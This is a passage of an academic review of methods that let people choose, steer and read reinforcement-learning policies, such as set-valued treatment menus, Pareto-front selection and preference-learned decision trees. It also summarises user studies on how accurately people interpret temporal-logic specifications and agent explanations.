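A set-valued policy gives each state a menu of one or more permitted actions, and the user picks from it. Fard and Pineau formalised the idea in 2011 for tasks with a known model. Tang and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns the menus from experience. The user first chooses a margin ζ, the share of the best achievable value that they are willing to give up. The algorithm then permits action a in state s if

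Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V\*(s)

Here V\*(s) is the value of the best policy. Q(s, a) is the value of taking a now and then making the worst permitted choice at every later step. The margin is a fraction rather than a fixed amount because a loss that hardly affects a healthy patient could be most of the remaining value for a very sick one.

Suppose a treatment has three steps. The standard dose earns 10 points at each step and a milder dose earns 9.1. There is no discounting, and the margin is 5%. The algorithm works backwards from the last step:

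| Step | Best total from here | Minimum allowed | Milder dose now, best choices later | Milder dose now, worst permitted choices later | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.1 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 30 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 | No |

A simpler rule would assume that the user makes the best choices later. It would permit the milder dose at step 1 as well, and a doctor who chose it at both steps would get 28.2 points, a loss of 6%. A more cautious rule would assume that every later choice uses up the full margin, so it would never permit the milder dose.

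Tang and colleagues prove that if the task never returns to an earlier state and no reward is negative, their rule has exactly one solution and even the worst choices stay within the margin. Without these conditions there may be no solution, as in the fishery. With a 5% margin, an action at low stock must be worth at least 45. If the menu contains only waiting, fishing once is worth 45.6, so the rule adds it. But then the manager could fish every year, which is worth only 30, so the rule removes it again. For a plan of fixed length, making the year part of the state avoids this, because no year repeats. The manager then gets a different menu for each year.

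In simulation, the method mostly behaved as intended. On a short chain of states with four actions each, a 5% margin left an average of 2.75 actions on the menu, and the worst choices earned 95.2% of the best return. An exact optimisation method found no larger menus at that margin. On a grid of ice and holes, the simpler rule exceeded the allowed loss at margins below 4% and offered only slightly more choice. In tasks that can return to earlier states, the menus sometimes failed to settle, especially with a large margin or a discount factor close to 1.

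Tang and colleagues also used the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. With a 5% margin, half the states had more than one permitted treatment, and healthier states tended to have more permitted treatments than sicker ones.

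Most of the alternatives were similar doses, but the algorithm also often treated the highest doses of both treatments as equivalent to giving neither, which is odd. The researchers, who included a critical care physician, suggest that these patients are so ill that either course leads to a similar outcome. Or the records may contain too few comparable patients who received the opposite treatment. In either case, a choice between the highest doses and no treatment is unlikely to help a doctor much.

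The guarantee does not apply to this task because the task has negative rewards and lets patients return to earlier states. The researchers therefore used the records to estimate what would happen if doctors chose from the menus roughly at random. No doctor chose from the menus in this study. The estimated return was 3% or 8% below that of the best policy, depending on the estimation method. The 8% loss exceeds the 5% margin, and the worst choices should lose more than random ones.

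A guarantee based on one estimated model can also fail because the model is wrong. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, therefore require the menus to stay within a loss limit under every model that the evidence allows. They measure the loss under each model by comparing the worst permitted choices with the best policy for that model. They prove that finding a violation is NP-hard, so instead of checking the limit exactly, their algorithms add an action only if a bound on the loss stays within the limit.

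They tested this on treatment for high blood pressure, with uncertain forecasts of each patient's blood pressure and cholesterol. The limit was 0.03 quality-adjusted life years, or about 11 days in full health. Of the 32 million US adults with several admissible treatments, 93.6% could be offered alternatives within this limit. When the researchers ignored the uncertainty, their construction met the limit for only 0.2%. These outcomes were modelled, not observed in patients, but the gap suggests that menus built from a single forecast can be far less safe than they seem.

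Planning for the worst choice may also be too pessimistic, since a doctor who departs from the top recommendation presumably has a reason. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) instead models how clinicians choose from a set and uses this model to estimate the set's value. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the model captures clinicians' choices. The paper applies the approach to data from trauma care and in-vitro fertilisation.

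### Choosing among trade-offs

When a task has several objectives, a policy has one return for each. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives the example of three policies with returns of (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0). None dominates another, so the best one depends on what the user cares about.

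Engineers often avoid the choice by giving each objective a weight and training one policy on the weighted sum. The user then has to state a preference before seeing what is possible. A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. If the middle policy in the example returned (4, 4), it would still be on the front, but no weights would select it, because with weights that add up to 1 it always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5. Reymond and colleagues train one network that takes the desired returns as an input. Users who change their minds can then switch policies without retraining.

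*TREX* gives returns for a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, which has to run fast and save energy. These are the scores of three policies trained on recordings of an expert agent under different weights:

| Weight on speed | Weight on saving energy | Speed return | Energy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 917 | 2,420 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2,423 | 1,718 |

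None of the policies dominates another. Moving from the first to the second loses about a third of a point of energy return for each point of speed gained, and moving from the second to the third loses almost two thirds. A user who values energy and speed points equally should pick the third policy, because its total is 4,141, compared with 3,910 for the "equal weights" policy. This is a good reason to let people choose by the scores rather than the weights.

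The scores do not describe how the robot moves. TREX addresses this in five steps:

1. It runs the expert agent under one set of weights and records its behaviour.
2. It cuts the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 steps and turns each segment into a list of numbers.
3. It groups similar segments into clusters.
4. It trains one policy on all the segments, and further policies that each leave out one cluster.
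5. It compares the returns of these policies.

A cluster matters to the trade-off if leaving it out raises one return and lowers the other. For the equal-weights robot, leaving out one cluster raised the speed return by 34% and lowered the energy return by 15%. Video clips showed that this cluster consisted of small, slow hops. Leaving out a cluster of longer strides lowered the speed return by 29% and raised the energy return by 11%. The attribution score is the difference between the two relative changes, each multiplied by its weight.

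A user can therefore learn that, in this policy, short hops save energy and long strides gain speed. The explanation is much weaker for the fastest policy, where leaving out any one cluster changed neither return by more than 5%. The policies in step 4 only imitate the expert agent, and in the energy-saving setting the imitation's speed return was 11% below the expert's. TREX thus explains an opaque policy through other opaque policies, and nobody used it to choose a policy in the tests.

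Policies with similar scores can also behave very differently. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* with a submarine that trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In their version, the treasures lie on both sides of the map, and policies next to each other on the Pareto front send the submarine in opposite directions. If one side were another country's waters, a naval officer would care a great deal about the direction, but the two returns don't show it.

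Their method records 50 runs of each policy, summarises the behaviour as a list of numbers, and flags pairs of policies that score similarly but behave very differently. An expert in the task then has to judge whether the difference matters. This seems sensible, because it directs the expert to the few comparisons where their knowledge is most likely to be useful.

### Choosing by comparing readable policies

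With hundreds of policies to choose from, a table of scores is of little use. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, instead ask the user to compare two policies at a time and use the answers to create better ones. Their system, PASTEL, works with decision trees and describes each tree by four attributes:

- its reward,
- its depth,
- its number of leaves,
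- whether it tests a particular input or, in the second task, takes a particular action.

PASTEL assumes that the user's liking for a tree is a weighted sum of these attributes, and it tries to learn the weights. It begins by distilling a neural policy into trees of various depths, as in VIPER, and by making several guesses at the weights. It then repeats this loop:

1. It sets aside every tree that another tree dominates on the attributes.
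2. From the remaining trees, it picks the pair whose comparison is most uncertain under the current guesses.
3. It asks the user which of the two they prefer.
4. It adjusts every guess to fit the answer better.
5. For each guess, it runs an evolutionary search. Trees with a high weighted sum become parents, exchange branches and undergo random changes, which produces new trees for the next round.

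When the questions run out, the guesses vote on the final tree.

The first step removes uninformative questions, leaving those where each tree is better than the other in some way. If one tree earns more reward and is also smaller, nearly everyone will prefer it, so the answer doesn't show how much reward the user would give up for a smaller tree.

The adjustment in step 4 is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose there are two attributes, reward and simplicity, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the current guess gives each a weight of 0.5. Tree A scores (0.9, 0.3) and tree B scores (0.7, 0.6), so the guess slightly favours B, by 0.65 to 0.60. If f is the chosen tree's attributes, g the other's, and w the weights, the update is

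w ← w + α (1 − p)(f − g)

where p is the probability that the guess gave to the user's choice and α is the step size. If the user picks A, then p is about 0.49. With α = 1 the weights become about 0.60 for reward and 0.35 for simplicity, and the new guess favours A. The user can inspect these weights at any time, which gives them a chance to notice that the system has misunderstood them.

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on CartPole and on a driving task in which the agent changes lanes to avoid potholes. They measured alignment on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is roughly the best tree that an evolutionary search can find when it knows the true weights. PASTEL scored higher than VIPER, which considers only reward, and higher than a method that keeps the winner of each comparison and tests it against a random challenger. The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time:

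| Version | Driving (40 questions) | CartPole (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, then the search | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| No filter on dominated trees | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random questions | 0.971 | 0.988 |

Most of the benefit comes from creating new trees and, in the driving task, from creating them between questions. When the system asked all its questions before creating new trees, those questions compared poor trees. The filter helps a little, and choosing the questions carefully makes almost no difference.

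All of the preference data came from simulated users. Each task had 35 of them, each defined by a set of weights, and a formula generated their answers with some randomness. This is close to a best case, since the simulated users had exactly the kind of preferences that PASTEL assumes and cared only about the four attributes it measures. A test of robustness to noise is hard to interpret because, under the paper's formula, the setting described as hardest produces the most consistent answers. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover preferences of this form from a few dozen answers, but not whether real experts have such preferences or can reliably compare two decision trees.

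Milani and colleagues acknowledge that they chose not to recruit users at this stage. They also warn that people may trust a system more just because it is labelled interpretable.

### Learning a readable reward from comparisons

People may find it easier to compare two agents' behavior than two trees. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) ask people which of two recorded runs they prefer and learn a reward function from the answers. The reward function is a decision tree in which each leaf assigns a reward to a region of states and actions. An ordinary agent then trains on this reward, so the user can read the goal but not the policy.

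The algorithm converts the comparisons into a score for each run and spreads that score evenly over the run's steps. It then grows a tree that separates high-scoring regions from low-scoring ones, and prunes the tree to balance accuracy against size. Each experiment used about 600 comparisons, which take a person roughly an hour.

Unlike PASTEL, this method has been tested with real users. In one experiment, 62 people compared runs from four simulated tasks in a survey. Agents trained on the resulting rewards learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum almost as well as agents trained on rewards learned from a perfect simulated judge. The method failed on the other two tasks, navigating a maze and driving a small car to a goal.

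The car's reward tree shows what went wrong. Two of its tests sensibly reward being near the goal, but others penalise leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point and, inside that corridor, reward facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful runs in the recordings went straight ahead, and the algorithm rewarded this common behaviour as if it had caused the success. In one late episode the agent drove forwards with the goal behind it and still earned one of its higher learned rewards.

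In another experiment, one person compared runs while the agent was still learning. The first reward for the spacecraft favoured being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. The researchers then spread the same number of comparisons over a longer part of training, which gave the person time to react to the crashes. The new reward tree penalised falling faster than a certain speed, and the landings became gentle.

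These cases are good evidence that a reward tree can expose a misunderstanding that a neural reward would hide. However, Bewley and Lecue read the trees themselves and knew the correct reward for each task. The survey participants supplied comparisons but did not check the trees, so the study does not show whether a domain expert would have found the faults.

### What the user learns by reading the chosen policy

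All of these methods rely on there being many acceptable policies. This is a problem for the user because the reasons visible in the chosen policy may be only one of several sets that lead to the same behaviour.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tested this with a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal policy, varying only the random starting numbers. A model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach, showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically and were certain to finish all five jobs.

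The researchers next ranked the ten inputs by how strongly each affected a network's output. All 82 networks took the same action in every situation they could reach, but their rankings differed. Fuel level came second in some and the taxi's position came second in others. The published rankings differ only in details and have, for example, the same input in first place. But a user who asked whether fuel or position affects the taxi's actions more would get an answer that depends on the network's random starting numbers.

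The differences between networks had consequences once the task changed. The table shows the probability that each of five such policies completes a longer task:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

A user could not have learned from any test on the original task that policy 2 was preferable. Gross and colleagues also did not show that a user could have predicted this from the input rankings.

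They also combined the five policies into one that permits any action that at least one of them would take. The combined policy contains a way to finish even ten jobs with certainty, which none of the five could do alone, but someone has to find it. The combined policy also doesn't limit how badly a user can choose, unlike the menus of Tang and colleagues.

The experiment used neural networks in one small environment, and the rankings explain the networks from outside, so another ranking method might have grouped them differently. This is less of a problem with readable policies, because the user reads the rule itself. Suppose that in a fishery's training data the stock falls below 0.5 exactly when the water is warmer than 18 degrees. On such data, a tree that stops fishing below 0.5 and a tree that stops fishing above 18 degrees behave identically, so watching them would never reveal the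 difference. A biologist who reads the two trees sees the difference at once and knows which will fail in a cold year with few fish. The Pong program that tracked the opponent instead of the ball had the same kind of fault.

The biologist cannot conclude from the first tree that the algorithm discovered the importance of stock size, because it could just as easily have produced the second tree. This is a reason to show experts several readable policies and to describe them by the inputs they use as well as by reward and size. PASTEL's fourth attribute does this for a single input in CartPole. Without it, the system could not distinguish two trees of the same size and reward, and would have no basis for asking the user about the one difference that an expert is best placed to judge.

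## Controlled experiments on whether people can read specifications and policies

Domain experts can choose between two trees or approve a formula only if they can work out what each one allows. Researchers have often assumed that they can. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with interpretability, and found 25 that claimed specifications are interpretable. Three cited social science research in support, and none had anyone other than the authors try to read the specifications. A few groups have now run experiments with readers. The results for formulas are discouraging, and there is much less evidence about policies.

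### Judging whether a specification is good enough

In an experiment by Siu and colleagues, 62 people judged STL specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to avoid the red agents, which never moved, and bring a flag back to its home area. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification, then chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
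- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

This is a test of validation, with winning as a stand-in for whatever a real user wants. A simple made-up example shows the difficulty:

G[0,30](distance to nearest red agent ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,20](at the flag)

A plan that fetches the flag and carries it home satisfies this formula. A plan that stops at the flag also satisfies it but doesn't win, so the formula is invalid. To answer correctly, a participant has to notice that the formula doesn't require carrying the flag home.

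Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. This was better than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three answers, but worse than the roughly 50% expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications were valid.

Most of the errors were approvals of faulty specifications. Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking once they find one winning plan. Approving a faulty specification is more dangerous than rejecting a sound one, because it leads to a faulty agent being deployed, whereas a wrong rejection mostly wastes time.

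The experiment also compared three formats: the raw formula, an indented English version with each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. The English version had no unfamiliar symbols, so such symbols are unlikely to be the main problem.

Thirteen of the participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logics. Participants with greater familiarity scored somewhat higher, but these 13 were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The others were only slightly more confident when they were right. A laboratory therefore could not use its reviewers' stated confidence to decide which judgements to double-check.

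### Building examples before answering

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), a team that included Siu, tried to improve these results in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. Their participants also judged whether a specification guaranteed a win, this time in a game where one agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. One group only read the specification and answered. A second group first had to draw paths on the map, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but software rejected any path that broke the specification.

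Fifty-five people completed the experiment. The main analysis excludes four who were thinking aloud and eight who met the researchers' criteria for having given up.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They did not differ significantly from each other, even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time. But each group had only about 15 people, and each person answered only ten questions. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a range for the effect of drawing with feedback from a 6-point loss to a 16-point gain, so the study is evidence against a dramatic improvement but could easily have missed a useful one.

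The participants' paths help explain their errors. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were meant to satisfy, so many participants had misunderstood the rules at a basic level. However, on invalid specifications, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied the specification. These participants could follow the rules but still drew the wrong conclusion. A single losing path makes a specification invalid, so finding three winning paths doesn't prove that it is valid. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for a way for it to get caught.

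Accuracy was 65% across the three groups, which looks like a large improvement on the 45% in the first study. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Points above guessing | 12 | 15 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
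| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |

Participants in the first study also had to say why a specification was invalid, whereas those in the second only had to say that it was. Excluding the people who gave up may have raised the second figure further. However, the second study used longer formulas, and the bias towards answering "valid" was not significant in it. In both studies, people extracted some information from a specification, but far too little to approve one on their own.

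### Short formulas that trained people misread

Both games require people to think about every plan that a specification allows. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked simpler questions about LTL, and people still made many errors. They began the project after two of them attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

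Their participants were students on a university logic course and 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, mostly from formal methods and artificial intelligence. They translated short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas. The table shows the share of incorrect answers:

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
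| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

One formula that caught people in every group describes a panel with a red light (a locomotive's engine in the 2022 version):

red ⇒ X X X red

Here is a sequence to test it on, with the light off at every later step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | on | off | off | on | off | off | off |

The formula red ⇒ X X X red has no G in front, so it applies only to the first step. The light is on at step 1 and again at step 4, so the sequence satisfies the formula. Many people instead read it as a rule that whenever the light is on, it is on again three steps later. That rule would be written G(red ⇒ X X X red), and the sequence violates it because the light is on at step 4 and off at step 7. If the light is off at step 1, the original formula holds whatever happens afterwards.

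People also made this mistake when writing formulas, where leaving out a G was the most common error. A doctor who wrote "dose ⇒ X X X blood test", where each step is one day, would get a rule that covers only the first day of treatment. A colleague reviewing the rule might well read it as if it said "whenever" and miss the error.

"Until" caused even more trouble. In LTL, φ U ψ requires ψ to happen at some point, but about half of the 2021 students gave at least one translation in which φ could continue forever. The first half of the rover's stricter formula, ¬measure U sample, requires the rover to collect a sample eventually. Someone with this misconception would think that a rover parked forever satisfies it. Other participants believed that φ has to stop being true when ψ begins, which the formula does not require.

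Reading formulas was easier than writing them for every group. This supports having a language model draft the formula and a person only check it. But the researchers still misread about one formula in seven, and these formulas were only a few symbols long.

### Shorter formulas, longer training and better tools

There are fair objections to the STL experiments, some raised by the researchers themselves. One is that the formulas were too long. A specification with 97 symbols is hard for anybody, and Siu and colleagues saw a slight tendency for people to make more errors on longer and more deeply nested specifications. But neither length nor nesting significantly predicted errors in either study, and Greenman and colleagues found many errors in very short formulas. Siu and colleagues also point out that most real robots would need longer rules than the ones they tested. Keeping formulas short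 is sensible but does not seem to be enough.

The objection about training is stronger, because participants in both STL experiments learned the game, and in many cases the notation, in the same session as the test. Hurley and colleagues note that the best evidence for learning by doing comes from courses that last a semester or more. The LTL researchers made fewer errors than the students, which suggests that experience helps, but they also answered fewer questions, some of which had clearer wording.

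One set of older studies on Z, another specification language, found that years of practice predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did, according to a summary by Siu and colleagues. In a separate study, students on a specification course interpreted 89% of symbols correctly but only 63% of incomplete operations. People can apparently learn what the symbols mean well before they can reason with them. A hospital could hardly ask its doctors for years of practice, though it could send them on a course.

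The most promising reply is that software can do the checking, but it can replace people only if the user's goal is stated precisely. In both games, "the blue team wins" is a precise condition, so a program could have replaced the participants by searching for a plan that satisfies the specification but loses. The researchers used this condition only so that each question had a definite answer. Real users often cannot write down everything they want, so a program could not determine which plans are bad. It could still choose plans for the user to judge.

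Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people plans that only just satisfy an STL specification, those with a robustness score near zero. This should work well for finding badly chosen thresholds. In the capture-the-flag formula above, it might pick out a plan that passes exactly two squares from a red agent, and the user could decide whether that is too close. The method seems less suited to finding missing requirements, because the plan that stops at the flag may satisfy the formula comfortably and so score well above zero.

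Siu and colleagues propose showing several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that people cannot simply say yes. They also recommend pairing each specification with examples of the behaviour it produces. Neither experiment included any of these ideas.

### Asking to see examples

Some tools use temporal logic without showing it to the user. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search recordings of an agent for behaviour that interests them. The researchers first asked volunteers to describe such behaviour freely, but requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" were too vague to search for. After several revisions, they settled on a form with drop-down menus.

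For an agent that drives on a motorway, a search works like this:

1. The user describes the first frame, for example "in lane 1, behind another car".
2. The user describes the last frame, for example "in lane 4".
3. The user can add a constraint on what happens in between, for example that "behind another car" changes.
4. The software turns these choices into a formula, here (lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ FG lane 4.
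5. It searches the recordings for stretches that satisfy the formula and plays them as video clips.

The formula uses a version of LTL for finite sequences, so FG lane 4 means that the clip ends in lane 4. In this task, users can form about 30,000 queries from five menus without seeing any logical symbols.

Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people without specialist knowledge and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six questions with four options each. They had to match a clip to the query that could have produced it, a description to a query, or a query to a description. Accuracy was significantly above the 25% expected from guessing on every question, and about 90% on four of the six.

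These scores are much higher than those in the STL experiments, but the task was also much easier. Participants only had to recognise what a query describes, rather than work out everything a rule permits. They also chose from ready-made answers, so the scores do not measure how well people write their own queries.

About 90% of the wrong answers had one of two causes. Some participants confused being behind a car with being in front of one. Others misunderstood the constraint on what happens between the first and last frames, mostly by ignoring it. This constraint is the part of the form that most needs temporal logic, so hiding the symbols did not remove the difficulty of thinking about sequences of events.

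In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI used the tool to look for faults in agents. They did better than people who watched a fixed selection of clips, and the researchers saw them form and test their own hypotheses about the agent. This is encouraging because the tool applied logic to a practical task without requiring anyone to read a formula. However, the search covers only recorded behavior, so while a clip of the agent cutting off another car proves that it sometimes does this, finding no such clip doesn't prove that it never does.

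### Predicting an action from a tree

Far fewer experiments have asked people to read a policy. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) distilled networks that play Atari games into trees and regression formulas. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning then used one of the trees to predict actions in Ms. Pac-Man. *ReShap*, a later paper by the same two researchers and a colleague, describes a similar study with 50 people. Participants in each study answered four questions and rated their trust in the tree at the end.

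One of the four questions in *ReShap* gives these values: feature 2 is 6,188, feature 4 is 765 and feature 12 is 6,893. With the tree from the earlier paper, a participant would answer it as follows:

1. Feature 12 is at most 14,173, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2,305, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6,695, so go left and choose action 7.

Anyone who can compare numbers can follow the tree to predict an action, even without knowing that the task is a video game. The features come from a network that compresses the screen into 16 numbers, which both papers acknowledge have no clear meaning. A participant could therefore predict every action correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was moving away from a ghost or into one. The tree is simulatable for a single decision in Lipton's terms, but following it gives experts nothing to check against their own knowledge.

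The questions in the *ReShap* study also do not match the tree that the paper presents for this agent. That tree begins with feature 13 and then tests features 7 and 11 on the path the paper traces, with thresholds between 0.8 and 20.1. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, nearly all in the thousands. They fit the tree from the earlier paper, so the answers probably provide little evidence about the new method. *ReShap* reports the answers, response times and trust ratings only in charts and does not state an overall accuracy.

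Neither study can show that a readable tree increases trust, although Qian and Zhao conclude that their method does. The plan was to have people rate both agents from clips, but both papers define their trust measure as a single rating of the tree, so there is no second rating to compare it with.

*ReShap* also prints trees cut to three levels for legibility, but reports rewards measured with the full trees. A person who reads a printed tree therefore learns only roughly what the tested policy does. Any claim that a policy is both readable and effective should show both for the same version of the policy.

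The human study in *ReShap* used only Ms. Pac-Man, but the paper also includes a tree that would make a much better test. This tree lands a simulated spacecraft using physical quantities as inputs. Along one path, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and is not rotating in the positive direction faster than 0.02. An engineer could object to this rule or ask why rotation matters.

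### Readers who know the field

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, students, or specialists in logic and machine learning. They judged games and puzzles that nobody works with in their job.

Experts who review a rule in their own field might do better because they know how things go wrong. The participants' worst habit was to stop at the first plan that worked. An intensive-care doctor who reads a rule for fluid doses may immediately think of a patient with failing kidneys, the kind of case a reviewer needs to find. Hurley and colleagues consider people who know the task more useful to test than novices, but testing them would require a more realistic task.

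However, domain knowledge could also lead an expert to see what they expect instead of what the formula contains. Siu and colleagues report that, in the research on Z, trained computer scientists tended to reason informally when a specification referred to real things. A fisheries manager who reads F(stock ≥ 0.8), which sets no deadline, may assume that it means "within a few years" because no sensible colleague would mean anything else. Someone who knew nothing about fish might be less likely to make that assumption.

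Working conditions also differ. Participants in the STL experiments worked alone in one session and earned a little money for each correct answer, with no penalty for approving something dangerous. Real reviewers may have weeks, colleagues and a simulator, and they may lose their jobs over a serious mistake. Faulty specifications may also be much rarer in their work than in the first study, where half were invalid. Siu and colleagues leave open how that rarity would affect the bias towards answering "valid". Reviewers may well find it harder to spot a faulty rule after approving many sound ones in a row.

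## Controlled experiments on steering, teamwork and trust

Someone who can read a policy accurately at a desk may not have time to read it while working beside the agent. Several groups have therefore studied people as they played alongside an agent, corrected it, or decided whether to let it take over. All the experiments used games or simulations, and most participants were young people at universities or paid volunteers recruited online.

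### Knowing what a teammate will do

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), participants each built a house in the video game Minecraft with a robot teammate. The house had four levels and 89 parts, such as planks, doors and stairs. The robot could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. The two shared materials through a chest, and the person could not send the robot messages.

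Two four-leaf decision trees controlled the robot. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used this inference to choose the robot's next action. The researchers wrote the trees by hand as a stand-in for a readable learned policy.

Their first experiment measured situational awareness, which is how well a person knows what is happening and what will happen next. Forty-eight people each watched three episodes of about ten minutes. In one episode they saw no explanation, in another a short phrase stating the output of the robot's trees, and in another the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted. The researchers interrupted every two minutes with multiple-choice questions at three levels:

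| Level | What participants had to know | Phrase, compared with nothing | Trees, compared with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the person and the robot are doing now | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | What the robot can do and which facts its policy uses | Better | Better |
| Projection | What the robot will do next, or would do in a changed situation | No significant gain | Better |

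The projection questions are close to a test of simulatability, and only the trees improved the answers. This is good evidence that a readable policy can help people predict an agent in a sequential task. But the trees were tiny, and the participants had nothing to do except watch.

### Reading and working at the same time

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience each built the house alone, then built it three times with the robot, once with each type of explanation. The researchers told participants they were working with three different robots, although the program was the same each time. Half the participants saw information from both trees, and the other half saw information only from the tree that chose the robot's actions.

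The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues divided the participants into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices". Novices finished significantly sooner with the phrase than with no explanation or with the trees, and the trees gave them no measurable benefit. Experts took longer with explanations than without them, and longer with information from both trees than from one.

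The trees therefore helped people predict the robot but did not help either group build faster. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already expected the robot to behave sensibly, so reading about its policy took more attention than it was worth. This seems plausible for a timed task, but it may not apply to a fisheries manager, who can study a tree for weeks before setting a quota.

The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers divided the participants after seeing their building times and several differences were barely statistically significant. Still, the fast builders are a rough stand-in for domain experts, since they knew the task well and did not need to know any machine learning. Designers should therefore test the assumption that domain experts benefit most from a full view of the policy.

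### Explanations from a learned policy

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used a learned policy instead of a handwritten one in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent share a kitchen and score points by delivering soups. The agent has a "manager" layer that chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a "worker" layer that makes the individual moves. Because each subtask has a name, software can turn the manager's choice into a sentence that tells the person what the agent is trying to do, but not why.

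The software gave an explanation only when it seemed useful, for example when the person blocked the agent's path, and waited at least six seconds between messages. Each of the 38 participants played four rounds of 80 seconds:

| Explanations | People | Average score | Average improvement per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 125 | 4.6 |
| Text on the screen | 14 | 113 | 8.0 |
| Speech | 10 | 116 | 11.2 |

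Participants with spoken explanations improved more than twice as fast as those with no explanations, but the difference in improvement between the three groups was not significant (p = 0.151). Nor was the difference between no explanations and both kinds combined (p = 0.087). Scores did not differ significantly either. The experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Confirming a difference in improvement of the size observed would take about 90 people.

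The trend is also less encouraging than it looks, because the speech group seems to have started lower and only caught up. If the scores in the table are averages over the four rounds, as they appear to be, the fitted line for the group without explanations would rise from about 118 to 132, and the line for the speech group from about 99 to 133. Speech may have distracted people in the first round, or these ten people may have begun as weaker players. A longer experiment could show whether the speech group would pull ahead.

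Participants reported a weaker bond with the agent when it gave explanations, the one result that survived correction for multiple comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the bond at 4.65 without explanations, 4.26 with text and 3.23 with speech. The manager reconsiders its choice of subtask at every step of the game, so the agent can announce one subtask and switch to another a moment later. A participant in the text group noticed that the agent would say it was "going to do A and then did B or C".

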